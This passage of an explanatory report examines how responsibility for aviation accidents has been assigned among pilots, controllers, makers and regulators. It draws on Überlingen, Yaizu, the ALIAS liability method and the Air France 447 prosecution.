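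Investigators reconstructed much of this sequence from a memory chip in the Tupolev's collision-avoidance computer, which had stored both aircraft's altitudes every second or two. Fire and impact had destroyed the Boeing's computer. The data can also be used to check Russia's dissenting statement, which BFU printed with its report. Russia argued that the Tupolev's crew could not follow the advisory to climb because they were by then at 35,500 feet and the controller had reported traffic above them. The stored data put the Tupolev at almost 36,000 feet when the first "climb" sounded, and it did not reach 35,500 for nearly 20 seconds. Russia's argument is better for the final advisory, "increase climb". Switzerland, whose air traffic control company had been in charge, wanted the report to list as a further cause that the Tupolev had descended through its assigned level of 35,000 feet. It had,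 but the Boeing descended through that level at the same moment, and the aircraft collided only 110 feet below it.

### The rule before and after

BFU blamed both the late order and the crew's decision to follow it, but it also listed the rules themselves among the causes. On the day of the collision, a pilot could find the following instructions in force:

| Source | Instruction to pilots |
|---|---|
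| ICAO flight procedures | Advisories are there to assist; use best judgement and full authority to resolve the conflict |
| ICAO Annex 10, a technical document | Avoid manoeuvres opposite to an advisory |
| European regulators' training leaflet, 1998 | If an advisory and a controller's instruction conflict, follow the advisory |
| Manufacturer's guide | The system is a backup to air traffic control, but follow its advisories except under emergency authority |
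| The Tupolev's operations manual | Carrying out controllers' instructions is the most important protection; never manoeuvre opposite to an advisory |

The Tupolev's crew followed the second-to-last clause of their manual and so violated the last one. A court looking in these documents for a standard of reasonable care would have found support for either side.

The gap was known before Überlingen. In June 2001, just over a year before that collision, an interim report by Japanese investigators attributed the near miss partly to manoeuvres that contradicted the automatic warning system (The Japan Times, *JAL near collision report released*, 2001). The investigators recommended a study of how pilots react to such warnings. According to Fullbrook, they did not ask for international rules giving the advisory priority over the controller's instructions until they had finished, after the collision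 over Germany. The BFU made the same request to ICAO on 1 October 2002.

ICAO changed its flight procedures in November 2003. Under the amended rule, quoted in ACAS II Bulletin, pilots who receive a resolution advisory (RA) must "follow the RA even if there is a conflict" with an air traffic control instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the RA.

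The case for an absolute rule is that advisories are paired, so a pilot who uses his own judgement overrides a plan for two cockpits when he can see only his own. The usual argument for discretion is that pilots may have information the system lacks, since it cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off. FAA guidance had addressed this in 2001 by letting a crew decline an advisory when they had definitely seen the traffic and could keep clear of it. It added that a crew who did not respond took over responsibility for the flight's safety. That provision was more useful than most of ICAO's because it assigned the risk along with the discretion. But Yaizu is evidence against the exception, because the 747's crew had the right aircraft in sight and still misjudged it.

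The rules for controllers already gave advisories some priority. When an aircraft left its assigned level to follow an advisory, the controller was no longer responsible for separating it from aircraft affected by the manoeuvre, and once the pilot had reported the advisory, the controller was not to interfere. Formally, the Zurich controller lost part of his responsibility when the Boeing started down, about two seconds after the advisories, but he learned of this only after the collision. The BFU therefore recommended that advisories appear automatically on controllers' screens.

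Clearer wording did not produce full compliance. In *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007), James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory used radar data from the Boston area to check how pilots responded to advisories to climb. Only 13% responded as promptly and strongly as the system's designers had assumed. Another 63% went the right way but too slowly or too gently, and 24% went the opposite way. Some of the pilots who went the opposite way had probably seen the other aircraft, and radar data cannot show who was in real danger. The data also covered only one American region. Still, a lawyer who cited a slow response as proof of negligence would have to admit that most pilots in the study also responded too slowly or too gently.

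One answer is to let the autopilot fly the collision-avoidance advisory, as Airbus later did. This applies Bainbridge's remedy of automating the response to failures that develop within seconds. European researchers applied the Legal Case, a method for finding liability risks during design, to newer collision-avoidance systems.

### Who answered for the two accidents

Japanese prosecutors charged the trainee controller and his supervisor with professional negligence. SKYbrary's *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001* records that the authorities did not pursue the case against the 747's captain. The Tokyo District Court acquitted both controllers, but the Tokyo High Court convicted them in April 2008. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by four votes to one on 26 October 2010, as The Japan Times' *Making the skies safe for air travel* (2010) reported. The supervisor received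 a suspended sentence of 18 months and the trainee one of 12 months, and both lost their jobs. The Japan Times' *Air traffic controllers guilty verdicts final* (2010) described them as the first controllers to be held criminally responsible for a near collision.

On the central question of causation, the majority held that the captain's choice to disregard his advisory did not break the link between the wrong order and the injuries, because the order had strongly influenced him and his response to it was not abnormal. They also accepted that the controllers were not solely responsible. The reasoning on causation is sound under the rules of 2001. If the advisory had already had clear priority, the controllers could have argued much more strongly that a crew who disobeyed it caused the injuries themselves. The gap in the international rules therefore weakened the controllers' defence, although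 neither of them had any say in those rules.

In Switzerland, the controller never stood trial because a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him in February 2004. Prosecutors charged eight other Skyguide employees, and in September 2007 the district court at Bülach convicted four of them of negligent homicide and acquitted the other four. Three of those convicted were managers, who received suspended prison sentences, and the fourth employee received a fine.

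The convictions rested on how Skyguide had organised the night shift, and BFU's evidence on this was strong. Under Skyguide's own conditions, listed in the appendices, one controller could work alone only if the radar and communications were working properly and the visual conflict alert was available. Neither condition held on 1 July. Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, asked in its dissenting statement how management could have tolerated an arrangement that broke these conditions. Skyguide accepted criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

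The Swiss outcome seems fairer than the Japanese one. A trainee who confuses two flight numbers under pressure has made a mistake that any controller could make, and a suspended sentence will not stop the next trainee from making it. A manager who leaves one person in charge of two workstations for years has time to reconsider, and the threat of prosecution might prompt him to. But criminal courts are used to judging direct errors by identifiable people, as in the Japanese trial, whereas responsibility for a staffing practice is spread over many people and years.

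Bashkirian Airlines sued the Federal Republic of Germany, and in July 2006 the regional court in Konstanz held the state liable rather than Skyguide. Air traffic control is a state function under German law, and the court found that Germany had never validly transferred it to a Swiss company. The letter of agreement determined who staffed the radar but did not relieve Germany of liability. Germany appealed, and the parties settled in 2013 before a higher court had ruled on the question. Spanish courts ordered the makers of the collision-avoidance equipment to compensate passengers' families, and Spain's Supreme Court upheld this in 2015.

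### Just culture and its critics

Controllers' and pilots' associations treated the Japanese case as a test of just culture, the rule that people are punished for gross negligence and wilful violations but not for honest mistakes. ATC Network's *Front line operators and Flight Safety Foundation criticize the conviction* defines it by whether people's actions were "commensurate with their experience and training". In January 2009 the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) joined pilots' groups in Tokyo to press the argument on the Supreme Court, according to IFATCA's *Japan's Opportunity to Improve Aviation Safety* (2009).

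The main argument against prosecuting people for errors is that it discourages reporting. Most dangerous errors hurt nobody and leave no wreckage, so an airline or a control centre learns about them only when the person who made them reports it, and people who expect prosecution will not. The usual evidence comes from Denmark, where parliament passed a law in 2001 that protected controllers who reported incidents. Reports rose from about 15 in the year before to 980 in the year after, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) by the Global Aviation Information Network, an industry group. Many of the extra reports were probably trivial, and the law also made reporting compulsory, so the protection cannot account for all of the increase, but a rise of that size is hard to explain without it.

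Critics of just culture reasonably ask who decides that a mistake was honest. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who supports the idea, argued in *Just Culture* (2007) that no line between error and gross negligence exists in the act itself, and that what matters is who has the power to draw it. If an employer draws it, the employer can shift blame down to the operator. If the profession draws it, injured passengers have reason to suspect that colleagues are protecting each other. Prosecutors and judges are independent of both but may know little about the work. Many legal systems also treat careless injury as a crime in other areas of life, so a surgeon or a lorry driver could fairly ask why controllers should be exempt.

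EU Regulation 376/2014, on the reporting of occurrences in civil aviation, made just culture part of European law and has applied since November 2015. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of a report, unless there was wilful misconduct or a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk. Member states may not start proceedings over inadvertent breaches they know of only through a report. This last protection is subject to national criminal law, however, and covers much less than the controllers' associations had wanted. It would not have helped the controllers at Yaizu even if Japan had been in the EU, because the authorities would have learned of an accident that injured a hundred people without a report. The regulation protects the reporting of near misses but leaves prosecutions after accidents mostly unchanged.

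### Which accident records a court may use

FlightGlobal reported that IFATCA also objected to prosecutors in the Japanese trial using material from the safety investigation as evidence. IFATCA said this went against ICAO's rules and would discourage people from cooperating with investigators.

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, makes prevention the sole objective of a safety investigation, which does not aim to assign blame. It restricts the use of cockpit voice recordings, witness statements, air traffic control recordings and investigators' draft reports for any other purpose. The restriction does not apply if the state's designated authority finds that the value of disclosure outweighs the likely harm to the current and future investigations. This balancing test is less absolute than IFATCA's complaint suggests. The list of protected records does not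 include the published final report. States can also notify ICAO that their law differs.

EU Regulation 996/2010 uses the same structure but protects a longer list of records. National authorities may release protected records if the benefit outweighs the domestic and international damage to safety investigations, and member states may narrow the cases in which they do so. Under the regulation, a safety recommendation must never create a presumption of blame or liability. Without that clause, a recommendation like BFU's that two controllers should always be on duty could count as an admission of fault by the company that received it.

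American courts exclude the finished report from damages claims, while English courts can admit it. Under 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), no part of a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, may be used in a civil action for damages over the accident. The rule is meant to stop the Board from becoming an expert witness for whichever side its conclusions favour. It covers the Board's own report, including the finding of probable cause, but not its staff's factual reports, which a jury may see. A claimant can therefore use the investigators' measurements but must pay experts to draw new conclusions from them.

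In England the question arose after a passenger died in the 2011 crash of a Tiger Moth, a vintage biplane. His family sued the pilot, relying on the Air Accidents Investigation Branch's report, and in *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014) the Court of Appeal held the report admissible. The pilot's side had cited an old rule that one court's findings cannot be used as evidence in another court's trial, because the second judge has to form his own view. The court answered that investigators are experts and that expert opinion is ordinary evidence. The judge would decide how much weight to give the report and could disregard any part that went beyond the investigators' expertise.

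IFATCA argued against admission because witnesses would hold back if their words could help a claimant. The Court of Appeal was not persuaded that admitting a published report would have this effect. That seems right for the report itself, since witnesses worried about liability already know that lawyers will read it and use it to choose experts. Fairness is a more serious problem, because investigators do not have to testify and the side they blame may have nobody to cross-examine. But excluding the report hurts whichever side has less money, which in accident cases is usually the family of the person who died. The English approach of admitting the report is better for these families, provided that judges discount untested conclusions. Juries, which often decide American damages claims, would find this harder.

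British courts have since applied the balancing test to cockpit recordings. In 2015 a Scottish court ordered investigators to give prosecutors the combined voice and data recorder from a helicopter that had crashed off Shetland in 2013, killing four people. In 2016 the English High Court let the police have cockpit film from the Shoreham air show crash, which killed eleven people, but refused them the statements the pilot had made to investigators. Unlike the film, the statements existed only because he had agreed to talk to investigators.

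## Assigning responsibility at the design stage in European air traffic, 2010–2016

Courts divided the responsibility for Cali, Yaizu and Überlingen years after each accident. Between 2010 and 2016, several European organisations tried to assign some responsibility earlier, while engineers and managers could still change the system. NATS asked its staff what automation was for and who should do what. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the EU's aviation regulator, looked for both design and training remedies for each known problem with cockpit automation. The ALIAS research project developed a method for forecasting who would be liable if a new system failed.

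### What NATS staff thought was missing

By 2012 NATS had a draft position paper on automation and wanted outsiders and its own experts to criticise it. Amaldi and Smoker collected opinions in three rounds. In December 2011 they sent out a survey, mainly to NATS officials, about the company's vision for automation, the role and responsibility of people, and the skills that people would need. Respondents had to explain what each problem was, why it mattered and what to do about it. NATS drew 14 problem statements from the replies, which the researchers sorted into six groups:

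1. Vision. NATS had no agreed account of what automation was meant to achieve or how far it should go, so people planned with different expectations.
2. Roles. Projects already relied on assumptions about what controllers would do and what machines would do, but nobody had made these assumptions explicit.
3. Safety and effectiveness. Automation would bring its full benefit only if NATS aimed it at specific known risks, and it could add new ones.
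4. Failure. Nobody had settled how roles would change after a technical fault or a cyber-attack. Planners assumed that controllers could go back to manual work, which would probably stop being true after a short period of automated operation.
5. People. NATS did not know how many controllers it would need or with what skills, although it planned major changes within a few years.
6. Assurance. NATS had no agreed and validated method for showing that people and machines would perform safely together.

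The respondents' worry about going back to manual work is Bainbridge's argument about fading skills, applied to their own control rooms. They added that if controllers lost the ability to work manually, "we might not have a mode to revert to".

About 70 people attended a workshop in April 2012, some from NATS and some from other industries. In one exercise they listed ways to make automation less safe and less likely to succeed, and then reversed the answers to get recommendations. They also considered the question from the position of a pilot, a controller, the safety regulator and NATS itself, and discussed what would help or hinder change. The most common proposals were:

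| Proposed activity | Votes |
|---|---|
| Define the future role of the controller | 15 |
| Develop a new model of the aviation system | 13 |
| Improve training strategy and delivery, and design for automation | 12 |
| Carry out a proper research and development phase | 11 |
| Produce an industry strategy led by NATS | 10 |
| Provide adequate and appropriate training | 9 |
| Understand system needs, requirements and levels of automation | 9 |
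| Recruit people with the right skills for the new operation | 8 |

The differences are small, and Amaldi and Smoker do not report how many votes each person had. Training and recruitment together received 29 of the 87 votes, almost twice as many as the controller's future role. None of the eight proposals mentions liability or the records a court might need.

In July 2012 about 25 people, including an invited specialist, again rated the 14 statements, which the researchers had regrouped into four themes: an agreed vision, the human role over time, the allocation of responsibility between people and machines, and supervision and leadership in teams. Participants rated all four as priorities but thought only the lack of an agreed vision needed immediate attention. That order makes sense, because nobody can allocate responsibility within a system whose purpose is undecided. But NATS was meanwhile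 planning projects that, according to its own staff, already contained unspoken decisions about responsibility.

The July group also suggested remedies for possible bad outcomes, some of them contradictory. For loss of skill, it suggested training in varied situations, never returning to manual control, and letting go of skills that the new systems would not need. Each implies a different legal duty. If NATS decided that controllers would never go back to manual control, a court could not reasonably blame one of them for handling traffic badly by hand.

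The study is weak evidence about how urgently a vision was needed. Amaldi and Smoker do not report how many people answered the survey, or the July ratings. People who accept an invitation to discuss automation policy are likely to think that the lack of one matters. The workshops therefore cannot show whether other air traffic services had the same problem. They are better evidence that the middle managers planning automation at NATS had no shared account of its purpose, since they would have known about one. Senior management may have had a vision that it never passed down, but that vision could not have guided the projects.

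### EASA's policy for cockpits

EASA was working on a similar policy for cockpits and cooperated informally with NATS in 2012. In November 2010 it had issued a bulletin recommending that airlines write automation policies. *Smoothing Automation's Path* (Werfelman, 2012) lists the topics the bulletin told airlines to cover, including levels of automation, communication between the pilots, monitoring and workload, with "fly the airplane" as the core philosophy. Like Delta's statement twenty years earlier, the list did not include liability.

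EASA (2013) published its own *Automation Policy* in May of that year. The agency's Internal Group on Personnel Training had produced it as follows:

1. The group collected more than 100 problems between crews and automation from accident reports, surveys and research, and sorted them into 17 themes.
2. For each problem it asked how better design could reduce it, and how better training could.
3. Experts rated each problem by its importance and by how they expected it to develop.
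4. The group checked which existing rules on aircraft design, pilot licensing and airline operations already dealt with the problem.
5. It listed possible improvements and ranked them.

The pairing of design and training is the most useful part for assigning responsibility. If a crew must select a level of automation that suits the task, the aircraft has to make that selection possible, and might advise on it. If the crew must check which level is on, the aircraft has to show it. Each duty of the pilot then has a matching duty of the designer, and a crew accused of choosing the wrong mode can ask whether the display made the choice clear. EASA made a similar point about safety, though not about law, when it argued that poor design demands more skill or more instructions from the user, so it is "reductive" to blame one element when the whole performs badly.

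EASA concluded that European aviation was well protected against these problems, provided that everyone applied all the rules and best practices well and uniformly. That is a large condition, and the agency still thought a number of problems needed more attention. To rank them, it ran an online survey from 30 April to 23 July 2012. There were 151 respondents, of whom 109 were pilots or worked in training, 19 came from authorities and accident investigation bodies, and 18 came from manufacturers, five of them answering officially. Only two worked in air traffic control. EASA divided the results into a group with wide agreement and a group with less:

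| | Wide agreement | Less agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Manual flying skills decline; automation engages, disengages or changes mode unexpectedly; managing it distracts crews from flying; crews spend too long diagnosing alarms; diagnostic systems cope badly with multiple failures; overriding automation in unforeseen situations causes surprise and stress; changing to degraded modes causes problems; data entry errors go unnoticed | Alarms name the condition but not the action to take; crews struggle to regain control when automation reaches its limits; the tasks left to them may exceed their capabilities; the aircraft tells them too little about failures |
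| Remedies | Better manual flying skills; better training in automation, in several forms; automation policies for each aircraft type | Published philosophies from manufacturers; better airline policies; a review of the certification rules for cockpit systems, alerts and flight guidance; passing designers' assumptions about crews on to trainers |

Five of the six widely agreed remedies concern pilots' skills and training, while the proposals to review certification rules fell into the lower group. This does not show that design mattered less, because EASA put an item in the higher group only if it had strong support overall, among pilots and trainers, and among manufacturers. A handful of manufacturers could therefore keep a design change out of the higher group even if most pilots wanted it. The policy gives no scores, so a reader cannot tell whether this happened. According to Werfelman,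 EASA's own experts had placed all four problems in the lower group among their twelve highest priorities before the survey. For an automation policy, the most serious item on the list is the possibility that a failure leaves pilots with tasks beyond their capabilities, because they could not then perform their duty.

In April 2013, EASA issued a bulletin encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand during simulator training and, when conditions were suitable, on ordinary flights. It recommended that airlines choose the occasions by workload, weather, traffic and the crew's experience, and use recorded flight data to check whether precision suffered. Bainbridge had proposed a similar remedy, regular practice, thirty years earlier, and the bulletin did not make it mandatory. The use of recorded data was an advance on the period of the Cali accident, when American Airlines' training records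 showed only passes and fails.

### How the Legal Case works

EASA's policy linked designers' duties to pilots' duties but did not cover liability. Marti and colleagues, who started the ALIAS project (Addressing the Liability Impact of Automated Systems), thought liability law was also out of date. It concentrated almost exclusively on pilots and controllers, although automation had turned some of their tasks into supervision. The European University Institute in Florence and Deep Blue, a company in Rome, ran ALIAS from 2011 to 2013 and continued it as ALIAS II from 2014 to 2016. The funding came through SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management.

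The project's main product was the Legal Case. A lawyer with knowledge of aviation leads a team of engineers and human-factors specialists through it, ideally while the system is still on the drawing board. Contissa, Sartor and colleagues (2013), in *Classification and Argumentation Maps as support tools for liability assessment in ATM*, set out four steps:

1. Understand the system. The team fills in a table showing how much of each stage of the task the machine performs, using stages much like those of Parasuraman and colleagues. Another table shows which duties fall on users, developers and managers. The team then lists possible failures. Some are active errors, such as a wrong instruction, that lead directly to an accident. Others are latent conditions, such as poor maintenance or understaffing, that can go unnoticed for years.
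2. Identify the liabilities. A chart links each kind of failure to the people and organisations who might have to answer for it. For example, if the processors in a collision-avoidance computer are too slow to update its advisories, the chart suggests product liability for the maker, and possibly liability for an organisation or its managers. The lawyer then tests each suggestion with an argument map.
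3. Propose measures. The team looks for ways to reduce, increase or move a liability until everyone involved can accept the result. A measure may be a change to the design, insurance or a contract clause.
4. Report and, if necessary, start again. If the parties agree, they write the results into the system's documents and their contracts. If they do not, they consider another allocation of liabilities or tasks, or reconsider whether to deploy the system.

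An argument map is a diagram in which arrows lead from boxes containing reasons to a box containing a conclusion, such as "the maker is liable". Other boxes attack a reason or the step from reason to conclusion, and those attacks can be attacked too. The project's map for faulty software starts from the assumption that the software is a product, as American courts had decided about aeronautical charts. The next step is a defect, for instance in the design. The maker can answer a claim of defective design by showing that the software met the state of the art when it was designed, but this defence fails if the maker has agreed in the sales contract to be strictly liable for software defects. The maker can also plead that it followed the technical standards, but Contissa and colleagues note that this is not enough by itself.

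The maps let an engineer see which fact decides the outcome and whether a different design or contract would change it. They show which arguments are available, but not how likely each is to succeed. Contissa and colleagues define legal risk as the probability and severity of an unwanted legal outcome, and the maps do not supply the probability, which an insurer would need to set a premium.

### A drone that does not stop

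The project had tried this kind of reasoning on an invented accident a year before it described the maps. *Liabilities and automation in aviation*, by Contissa, Sartor and colleagues, describes a remotely piloted cargo aircraft flying among ordinary traffic. Near its destination, the radio link partly fails, so the pilot on the ground still receives data from the aircraft but cannot command it. The backup control station is too far away to help. The pilot tells the air traffic controller, and both trust the aircraft to follow its flight plan, avoid other traffic and land by itself. As a precaution, the controller keeps other aircraft away and the tower reserves a runway. The aircraft lands perfectly but fails to slow down, leaves the runway and hits an airport building.

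| Party | Why it might be liable | What would help its defence |
|---|---|---|
| Remote pilot | International guidance gives him ultimate responsibility for safe operation | He reported the fault, and nothing he did caused the damage |
| Controller | He is responsible for the safety of the traffic | He did not rely on the aircraft to avoid others |
| Air traffic service | It answers for its controllers' errors | The controllers made none |
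| Company operating the drone | It was in control of a dangerous activity | Somebody proves another specific cause |
| Maker or seller | The aircraft had a defect, or came without a warning that would have prevented the accident | Nobody can find a defect |
| Maintenance firm | It did its work carelessly or broke its contract | The work was sound |

The two people handling the aircraft are unlikely to be liable, and the loss falls on the companies. The controller is protected only because he did not trust the drone. If he had left other aircraft nearby and relied on the drone to avoid them, Contissa and colleagues think he could have faced a charge of negligence, even though he had no means of controlling it. His duty is therefore to judge how far to trust a system he cannot inspect. To hold controllers to that duty fairly, an air traffic service would have to tell them what to do when a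 link fails, including how much room to leave.

Whether the operating company, the maker or the maintenance firm pays depends on why the aircraft did not slow down. If nobody can find out, the company that controlled it pays. The operating company therefore has a strong reason to insist before buying that the aircraft keep a log of speed and braking commands that it can read without the maker's help. A designer could add such a log cheaply. Contissa and colleagues also noted that the lost link had in practice turned a remotely piloted aircraft into an autonomous one, a class that international regulators did not yet plan to admit to civil airspace.

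### The trial on a new collision-avoidance system

ALIAS II tested the full method on remotely piloted aircraft and on ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS. According to SESAR Joint Undertaking's *ALIAS II* (2016), the project's final report, the ACAS X study dealt with ADS-B, a technique in which aircraft broadcast their own positions. The TCAS used by the crews at Überlingen measured other aircraft's distance by interrogating them, while a system that relies on broadcasts depends on equipment in the other aircraft to report their positions.

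The final report does not set out whom the study expected to be liable, but the maps show how liability might be argued. For example, an airliner's faulty equipment might broadcast the wrong position, and ACAS X on another aircraft might then issue an advisory that steers its crew into the airliner.

- The pilot has had a duty to follow advisories since 2003 and cannot check the data behind this one. A claim that he was negligent is weak unless he could see the danger for himself.
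- The controller did not issue the instruction and is no longer responsible for keeping the aircraft apart once it has left its assigned level to follow an advisory.
- The maker of ACAS X faces a claim that relying on an unverified position was a defective design. It can answer that it built the system to the published standard, but this is not a complete defence.
- The airline that sent the false position, its maintenance firm and the maker of the faulty equipment may all share the liability. The body that wrote the standard is probably safe, because Contissa and colleagues found that only reckless behaviour seems to make standard-setters liable.

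Before automation, a wrong avoiding manoeuvre would normally have been an error by the pilot or the controller. In this case both have followed their rules, so claims are made against the suppliers and the other airline instead. The obvious safeguard is to have the computer check a broadcast position against its own radio measurement before it issues an advisory. This reduces the danger and strengthens the maker's defence. However, a maker who considered the check during a Legal Case and left it out to save money would be in a worse legal position than one who never thought of it.

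### How far the forecasts can be trusted

Few people outside the project used the method. The first application was in June 2013 with EUROCONTROL. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report*, which covers the years to 2013, describes the method's maturity as "still too low". In the later trials, groups of aviation experts represented the future users, while the ALIAS team ran the process. The ACAS X group included the chairman of the European working group on collision-avoidance standards, so the results reached people who could act on them. The experts found the method generally easy to follow and its proposed measures useful. Judges and insurers commented on the results at a conference in Florence in October 2015, and the team changed several steps in response.

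The SESAR Joint Undertaking presents these trials as a validation of the method, but they tested whether people liked using it, not whether its forecasts were right. According to the report, each application also needs continuous guidance from experts and depends heavily on the project's own members. The project's online network had attracted about 230 people, most of them from universities and research institutes. Law firms and insurers, whose work requires them to predict court decisions, were the least represented, although the team had expected them to be the most active in the legal analysis.

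The method can also be applied to past accidents, so its forecasts could be tested against old judgments. But a good match would prove little, because the team had built its classification of liabilities partly from those accidents. The team also made factual errors. Contissa and colleagues wrote that at Überlingen the freighter's crew followed the controller and the Tupolev's crew followed the advisory, when the reverse was true. They also wrote that the Zurich controller was acquitted, but the trial began three years after his death.

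The method also mixes prediction with advocacy. One of its principles is that people can understand liability only by looking at the whole system, which should help prevent unfair treatment of individual operators. This is well supported as a view of how accidents happen, but it may be wrong as a forecast of what judges will do. The 2013 report describes a seminar in Rome at which speakers reviewed the trials after three Italian accidents and found that some courts had put most of the responsibility on the person closest to the accident. A designer who wants to know whether a controller could go to prison needs to know about such rulings, however unfair they are.

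Designers' forecasts of liability do not bind courts. Contissa and colleagues allow for this by including "uncertain future legal decisions" in their definition of legal risk. Judges who hear the same evidence can disagree. In 2001 an airliner taking off from Linate airport in Milan hit a business jet that had taxied onto the runway, and 118 people died. The trial court sentenced the airport director to eight years in prison, and the appeal court cleared him in 2006. The applicable law is also hard to predict. When families of the Überlingen victims sued the makers of the collision-avoidance equipment, a court in Barcelona applied Arizona law to one company and New Jersey law to the other. It found both liable because the pilot's guide did not make clear that an advisory takes priority over a controller's order, and it rejected two alleged technical defects as unproven. Engineers looking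 for faulty components might have missed the problem in the guide.

The contracts that come out of a Legal Case bind the companies that sign them, and can settle which company finally bears a loss and who must insure against it. After the Linate accident, the aviation authority, the air traffic service, the airport and the two airlines set up a fund to pay victims, each contributing equally up to €25 million. They could have agreed on the same shares beforehand. But such a contract does not bind injured people or prosecutors, and since 1985 EU product liability law has not allowed a maker to exclude its liability to an injured person.

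Writing the forecast down also creates a legal risk. In countries where courts can order companies to disclose documents, a claimant might obtain the report and use it to show that the maker knew about a hazard. Lawyer-client confidentiality may not protect a document that several companies have shared. This risk could make companies reluctant to take part, or tempt them to write vague reports. It is still a poor reason not to look for hazards, because safety assessments carry the same risk and aviation has long required them. Companies that take part need to record which measures they adopted and why they rejected the others.

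IFATCA, the controllers' federation, has since addressed the question from the operator's side. Its automation policy requires clear legal responsibilities for controllers who work with automated systems, and says controllers should not be liable for incidents caused by inaccurate data they could not check. An air traffic service could write this rule into its disciplinary code and agree to pay its controllers' legal costs, but it could not promise them immunity from prosecution. The rule also only partly solves the drone controller's problem. He cannot check whether the aircraft will avoid other traffic, but he can keep other traffic away from it, and a court may expect him to do so.

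## What designers may assume about pilots: Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX, 2009–2026

IFATCA's rule would excuse a controller who relied on data he could not check. Aircraft makers have long assumed nearly the opposite about pilots. When a maker assesses the risk of a sensor feeding an aircraft false data, it may assume that the crew will notice, identify the fault and deal with it at once. Pilots rarely see these safety assessments, so they can have a duty that nobody has told them about. The crashes of an Air France Airbus in 2009 and two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019 led investigators and courts to examine that duty.

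### The duty inside a safety assessment

To get an airliner approved, the maker lists the ways each system can fail and rates the effect of each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The worse the rating, the rarer the failure has to be. As a rough guide, regulators accept a major failure once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million and a catastrophic one once in a billion. A major failure might make the aircraft harder to control, remove a backup or add to the crew's workload. Often the maker can rate a failure as major, rather than hazardous or catastrophic, only by assuming that the crew will respond correctly.

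This assumption can require crews to be extremely reliable. If a failure happens once in 100,000 hours and destroys the aircraft whenever the crew mishandles it, crashes from this cause stay within the once-in-a-billion-hours limit only if crews mishandle it no more than once in 10,000 times. If they mishandle it once in 100 times, the failure has to be 100 times rarer, which is the standard for a hazardous failure. Makers do not normally calculate this, because official guidance treats the probability of crew error as something nobody can usefully calculate. A few test pilots in a simulator could not demonstrate such a low error rate anyway. The Boston radar study of collision-avoidance advisories gives some idea of how far real responses can fall short.

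### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. This account relies mainly on *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigators. The Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet when the captain left the cockpit at around 2:02 a.m. UTC, leaving two copilots in charge. At 2:10:05 the airspeed readings became wrong, probably because ice crystals had blocked the pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that sense airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode called alternate law, which does not stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose.

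Airbus's procedure for losing airspeed readings was to set a known nose attitude and engine power, which together keep the aircraft at a safe speed, and wait for the probes to clear. The copilot who was flying instead moved his stick from side to side almost as far as it would go and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, according to Flight Safety Foundation's account of BEA's findings. The aircraft climbed rapidly and lost speed. The stall warning sounded twice, briefly, and then continuously for almost a minute, but neither copilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected. By then the aircraft had stalled, and it stayed stalled until it hit the sea at 2:14:28.

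Below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings of the wings' angle to the air as invalid and switched off the stall warning. The warning therefore stopped when the stall was at its worst and returned when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do.

BEA's summary lists six events that led to the crash, and all but the first are things the crew did or failed to do. This resembles the list of probable causes after Cali. But BEA also looked for reasons. In a presentation of the report, BEA (2012) said that the crew had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, and that no display clearly told them the computers had found the speeds inconsistent. It also thought that surprise had weakened the way the two copilots shared the work.

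The crew's reaction was also less unusual than it looked. BEA examined 13 earlier cases in which Airbus A330s and A340s had temporarily lost reliable airspeed in cruise. It found little sign that those crews had carried out the steps they were supposed to know by heart, and some had not recognised the problem at all. None of those aircraft crashed, but the assumption that crews would apply the procedure had already failed in service.

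### The French prosecution

The criminal case took 17 years. Investigating judges dismissed it in August 2019, an appeal chamber sent Airbus and Air France to trial in May 2021, and the trial court acquitted both in April 2023. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), that court found some errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash. The companies remained civilly liable despite the acquittal.

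Causation mattered so much because, under French law, ordinary negligence is enough to convict a company of manslaughter even if it contributed indirectly to a death, whereas an individual who contributed indirectly must have committed a serious fault. The prosecution must still show that the company's negligence certainly contributed to the death. The companies' faults could have done so only by affecting what the pilots did, so the judges had to decide whether better information and training would have changed how two surprised copilots behaved.

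Prosecutors had themselves asked for an acquittal at the first trial. They then appealed, and in November 2025, at the end of an eight-week hearing, they asked for convictions, as Bir (2026), in *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*, reported. On 21 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026), the city's court of appeal, convicted both companies and fined each €225,000, the maximum. The faults come from the court's own summary, Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026):

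| Company | Fault | What the court thought it led to |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus | The cockpit's alert screen did not show a general message explaining the cause of the failure, although earlier incidents had affected all three probes | The crew lacked an explanation in the first seconds |
| Airbus | It had not introduced a stall-recovery procedure before the accident | The crew did not recover, although experts thought the aircraft could still be saved at 35,000 feet |
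| Airbus | It kept the failure at "major" when it should have been "hazardous" | EASA was in no position to order changes to procedures and training, and the aircraft kept flying |
| Airbus | It was slow to inform airlines about the icing incidents | Airlines put off decisions on training |
| Air France | Its training was missing or unsuitable | The crew could not respond to the failure |
| Air France | It made poor use of its own crews' reports of icing incidents in 2008 and 2009 | Pilots did not get information they needed |

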